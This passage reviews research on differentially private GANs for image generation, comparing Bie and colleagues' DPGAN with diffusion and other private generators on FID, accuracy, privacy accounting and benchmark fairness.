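At ε = 10, the best DPGAN that Bie and colleagues trained reached an FID of 12.8 on MNIST, and classifiers trained on its images recognized 95.1% of real test digits. The best published figures they found for other private GANs were an FID of 61.34, from GS-WGAN, and an accuracy of 80.92%, from G-PATE. Their DPGAN also led on FashionMNIST, with an FID of 62.3 compared with 131.34 and an accuracy of 74.7% compared with 70.61%.

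Those scores come from the adaptive schedule. Even the plain version, with a fixed n_D and batches of 128, beat every other private GAN in the comparison on both datasets and both measures, at ε = 10 and at ε = 1. The smallest margin was in accuracy on FashionMNIST at ε = 1, where the plain version scored 64.9% and DataLens scored 64.78%.

### Other kinds of generator

Several private image-generation methods that are not GANs in the usual sense did better. DP-MERF adds noise once, to the average features of the real images, and trains a generator to match that average. DP-Sinkhorn, which Bie co-wrote, replaces the discriminator with a mathematical distance between batches of real and fake images. PSG has no generator and produces only 20 images per class, optimized for training a classifier.

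DPDM is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues trained it with DPSGD and released it in 2022, independently of the work on DPGAN. The scores at ε = 10 were:

| Method | MNIST FID | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST FID | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN (Bie and colleagues) | 12.8 | 95.1% | 62.3 | 74.7% |
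| DP-MERF | 116.3 | 82.1% | 132.6 | 75.5% |
| DP-Sinkhorn | 48.4 | 83.2% | 128.3 | 75.1% |
| PSG | none | 95.6% | none | 77.7% |
| DPDM | 5.01 | 97.3% | 18.6 | 84.9% |

All four had higher accuracy than the DPGAN on FashionMNIST. DP-MERF and DP-Sinkhorn beat it by less than a point, and their images were much further from the real ones than the DPGAN's were. PSG has no FID because 200 images are too few to calculate one.

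DPDM was better on every measure. Even at ε = 1 it reached 95.3% on MNIST, about what the DPGAN reached at ε = 10. On FashionMNIST, the GAN of Bie and colleagues reached only 79.5% accuracy when they trained it without any privacy, so part of the gap with DPDM comes from the GAN itself, not from the noise added for privacy.

DPDM needs more computation than DPGAN. Its best MNIST models took a day on eight V100 graphics cards, while the best DPGAN run took about seven and a half hours on one A40. Bie and colleagues acknowledged that DPDM was better, but argued that GANs were still popular and that people already using one would want to know how to make it private.

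### Faces

CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, was a harder test. Bie and colleagues shrank the photographs to 32×32 pixels and used the dataset's gender label as the class. They set δ to 10⁻⁶ because the customary 10⁻⁵ is larger than 1/182,637, where 182,637 is the number of training images. Training took almost four days on one A40 GPU.

The generated faces had an FID of 170.8, worse than 21.1 for DPDM and 30.0 for the same kind of GAN trained without privacy. Yet classifiers trained on these faces reached 82.4% accuracy, the best reported at the time, compared with 76.3% for DP-Sinkhorn. DPDM had no accuracy score because it generated faces without labels.

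The accuracy is less impressive than it looks. About 61% of the test faces are labelled female, so a classifier that always answers "female" is right 61% of the time. The DPGAN's accuracy also varied by several percentage points between runs. A classifier can probably learn much about the label from hair and outline, even when the generated faces are poor.

### Two values of ε for one run

Bie and colleagues give two values of ε, 10 and 9.32, for the same runs on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The noise and number of steps are identical, and only the privacy accounting differs.

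The default accounting method in Opacus summarizes the privacy loss of each step, adds up the summaries and converts the total to ε. This overstates the loss somewhat. A newer method by Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz gives a tighter upper limit by numerically tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss. It gives ε = 9.32 for these runs, 9.39 for the CelebA run and 0.912 for the runs at ε = 1.

Bie, Kamath and Zhang trained until the older method gave a figure of 10, because earlier papers had used that method or looser ones. The tighter figure roughly halves the largest possible change in the probability of any output, but it doesn't affect how the training methods rank.

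### Was the comparison fair?

Bie and colleagues copied the scores for rival methods from earlier papers instead of running the methods again. Such scores can vary a lot between papers. For DPGAN on MNIST at ε = 10, Chen and colleagues reported an FID of 179 and an accuracy of 63%, while Long and colleagues reported 305 and 80%. For each rival method, the comparison uses the best accuracy among all the classifiers that the earlier paper tried, which favours the rival methods.

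Tuning is a more serious problem, because every run uses the private data. On MNIST, the search over batch size, noise level and n_D covered up to 108 combinations at each privacy level. If a hospital made 20 runs at ε = 10 and released the best one, adding up the privacy losses would give ε = 200. Liu and Talwar showed in 2019 that a more careful selection procedure can keep the total privacy loss to a small multiple of a single run's, but the published ε doesn't include even this smaller increase.

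In an appendix, Bie and colleagues reply that they reported their best settings to match earlier work. They concede that a setting that depends heavily on the dataset can make a method worse overall once the search for it is accounted for. They designed the adaptive schedule partly for this reason, and they reused their MNIST settings on FashionMNIST to check that the method was not too brittle. They also argue that accounting for tuning does not affect their finding that n_D matters.

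That last point is right, because the runs with different n_D had the same privacy budget and otherwise the same settings. The claim to beat other GANs is more open to doubt, but it doesn't depend on precise tuning. With ordinary batches, n_D values of 50, 100 and 200 all gave an FID on MNIST less than half that of GS-WGAN, while n_D = 10 gave a worse FID than GS-WGAN. A user would have needed to know that n_D should be high, but not its exact value.

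### How reliable the older scores are

The replication study of PATE-GAN by Ganev and colleagues shows how uncertain a published baseline can be. They ran six implementations at ε = 1 on the four public tabular datasets from the original paper and measured how well classifiers trained on the synthetic records ranked positive cases above negative ones. The average advantage over guessing was 25% to 77% smaller than in the published results.

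They found a likely explanation for the shortfall in one implementation. When they let the program copy the exact share of positive and negative cases from the real data, the shortfall dropped from 24.6% to 3.3%. Copying those shares reveals something about the data, but the program did not count this towards ε.

The six programs contained 19 privacy violations. One added too little noise because its programmers had typed Python's symbol for a different operation instead of the one for raising a number to a power. Two others greatly overstated the privacy loss because of an accounting error, so training would stop too early. Faulty code can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is.

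The PATE-GAN paper reported that its method always beat DPGAN. Ganev and colleagues found that the six PATE-GAN implementations beat that paper's DPGAN scores in only 13 of 24 comparisons. This evidence comes from tabular data, so it can't be used to correct the PATE-GAN scores for images, but it is a good reason not to rely on small differences between copied results.

### A direct test on MNIST

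Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025), in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, reused the GAN of Bie and colleagues with both a fixed n_D and the adaptive schedule. They compared it with diffusion models based on DPDM and got these FIDs on MNIST:

| ε | GAN, fixed n_D | GAN, adaptive n_D | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.7 | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 101.8 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
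| 1 | 183.2 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

The scores are worse than the original ones, probably because each model was trained on less than half of MNIST. At ε = 10, the adaptive schedule helped more than it did in the original experiments, and at ε = 1, the GAN scored almost the same as the diffusion model.

Sebag and colleagues kept the other images for membership inference attacks, which are attempts to work out whether a particular image was in the training set. At ε = 10, the attacks were right 50% to 51% of the time against the GANs, no better than guessing, and 58% of the time against the diffusion model. At ε = 1, the figures were 51% and 55%.

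They argue that diffusion models are more exposed because their training gives a large weight to images with very little noise, which increases the influence of each training example. But their proof compares upper limits on leakage, and a model with a higher limit does not necessarily leak more. They also used different attacks on the two kinds of model. The attack on the GANs used the discriminator's scores, which someone with only the generator would not have. The results suggest that private GANs may leak less in practice, but the formal guarantee is the same for both.

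### A benchmark with common rules

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *DPImageBench*, running twelve private image generators on seven datasets. They built their DP-GAN on the code of Xie and colleagues, gave it the networks of BigGAN, a newer GAN design, and used batches of 4,096. They do not cite the work on n_D. Their results are only indirect evidence on *Private GANs, Revisited*, because they show how well a modern DPGAN performs but not how much the additional discriminator steps help.

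They also corrected a common mistake in measuring accuracy. A classifier's accuracy changes during training, and many researchers had reported the accuracy of whichever version did best on the real test images. Using the test images to choose the version inflates the score, and it also uses sensitive images without counting the privacy loss. GS-WGAN was originally evaluated this way, while DPDM's classifier was chosen using synthetic images, so the accuracies that Bie and colleagues collected were not all measured the same way.

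Gong and colleagues instead set aside some real images for choosing the classifier. They count how many of these images each version of the classifier labels correctly, add random noise to the counts and pick the version with the highest noisy count. At ε = 1 the noise typically changes a count by about one image out of 5,000 on MNIST, so it hardly affects the choice. They don't train the generator on the set-aside images, so this step does not raise the total ε.

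On average, the correction lowered accuracy by 1.33 points at ε = 1 and 1.12 points at ε = 10. Some scores fell much more, such as DP-GAN's on FashionMNIST, which dropped 6.2 points at ε = 10.

The corrected accuracies are below. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs of objects and animals, EuroSAT contains satellite images, and Camelyon contains images of lymph-node tissue.

| Dataset | DP-GAN, ε = 1 | DPDM, ε = 1 | DP-GAN, ε = 10 | DPDM, ε = 10 | GS-WGAN, ε = 10 |
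|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.4% | 89.2% | 92.7% | 97.7% | 75.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 71.8% | 76.4% | 70.3% | 85.6% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.2% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 36.8% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| EuroSAT | 39.4% | 48.8% | 38.2% | 72.8% | 29.7% |
| CelebA | 77.9% | 74.5% | 89.2% | 91.8% | 61.5% |
| Camelyon | 83.2% | 80.6% | 79.6% | 79.5% | 58.9% |

DP-GAN beat GS-WGAN on all seven datasets at both ε = 1 and ε = 10. This reverses the ranking that had led researchers away from DPGAN. DP-GAN also beat DPDM on three datasets at ε = 1, but at ε = 10 DPDM did better on six and tied on Camelyon.

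Raising ε tenfold barely improved DP-GAN's results, except on CelebA, so privacy noise may not have been its main limit. Longer training might have helped, since on MNIST DP-GAN processed about a tenth as many images during training as the best run by Bie and colleagues.

On CelebA at 32×32 pixels, DP-GAN had an FID of 31.7, close to DPDM's 28.8 and far below the 170.8 that Bie and colleagues reported in 2023. The settings differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the poor quality of their faces was not due to a limit of private GANs in general.

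DP-GAN did worse on larger images. At 64×64 pixels, its FID rose to 395 and its accuracy fell to 61.8%, about the same as that of a classifier that always answers "female". DPDM's accuracy was 78.7%.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, PrivImage had the highest accuracy, 78.4%, compared with 30.5% for DP-GAN. PrivImage first trains a diffusion model on public images chosen to resemble the private ones, then trains it further on the private data with DPSGD. Public data explains much of the gap. When Gong and colleagues first trained a DPDM-type model on the public ImageNet dataset, its accuracy rose from 36.8% to 70.1%. The same step lowered DP-GAN's accuracy slightly, to 28.1%.

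### What follows for private synthetic data

Bie and colleagues concluded that anyone who proposes a new private generator should first compare it with an ordinary model trained by well-tuned DPSGD, because their own GANs and DPDM had both beaten nearly all the methods designed specially for privacy. Similar findings had already appeared for image classification and language models.

The lesson holds less well when privacy is very strict. At ε = 0.2 on FashionMNIST, Gong and colleagues got the best accuracy, about 71%, from DP-MERF and the related method DP-Kernel. Both methods need less noise because they add it to a few summary quantities instead of to every gradient.

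A diffusion model is now usually the better choice for a new image project, especially if suitable public images exist. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes GANs as early attempts at private image generation. A tuned DPGAN still makes sense for someone who already has a GAN, has little computing power or needs a strong baseline.

Many hospitals and banks hold tables rather than images. For tables, the strongest methods have usually measured noisy counts for small groups of columns and built records to match those counts. In earlier tests, private GANs failed to preserve even basic statistics of a table. Bie and colleagues speculated that their techniques might help, but did not test this.

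Jia and colleagues have since provided some support. On a table of California house prices at ε = 1, a model trained on their GAN's records explained about 50% of the variation in real prices, compared with 29% for the best competing method and 86% for a model trained on real records. At ε = 5, AIM, one of the count-based methods, did slightly better with the same type of model. Their GAN also generates columns one at a time and learns which columns depend on which, so extra discriminator steps can explain only part of its performance.

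Kamath, Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini raised two concerns about public pretraining in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*. They argued that data collected from the web may itself be sensitive, even though anyone can download it. They also doubted that standard benchmarks show how well publicly pretrained models would work on truly private data, which may look nothing like the web.

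Kamath has also worked on better comparisons. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with Tramèr and others, proposes tests that cover varied datasets and treat training with and without additional data as separate settings. The group reran established techniques to see which still help in each setting, and opened a public leaderboard. The tests are for classifiers, so researchers working on image generators would still need a benchmark like that of Gong and colleagues.
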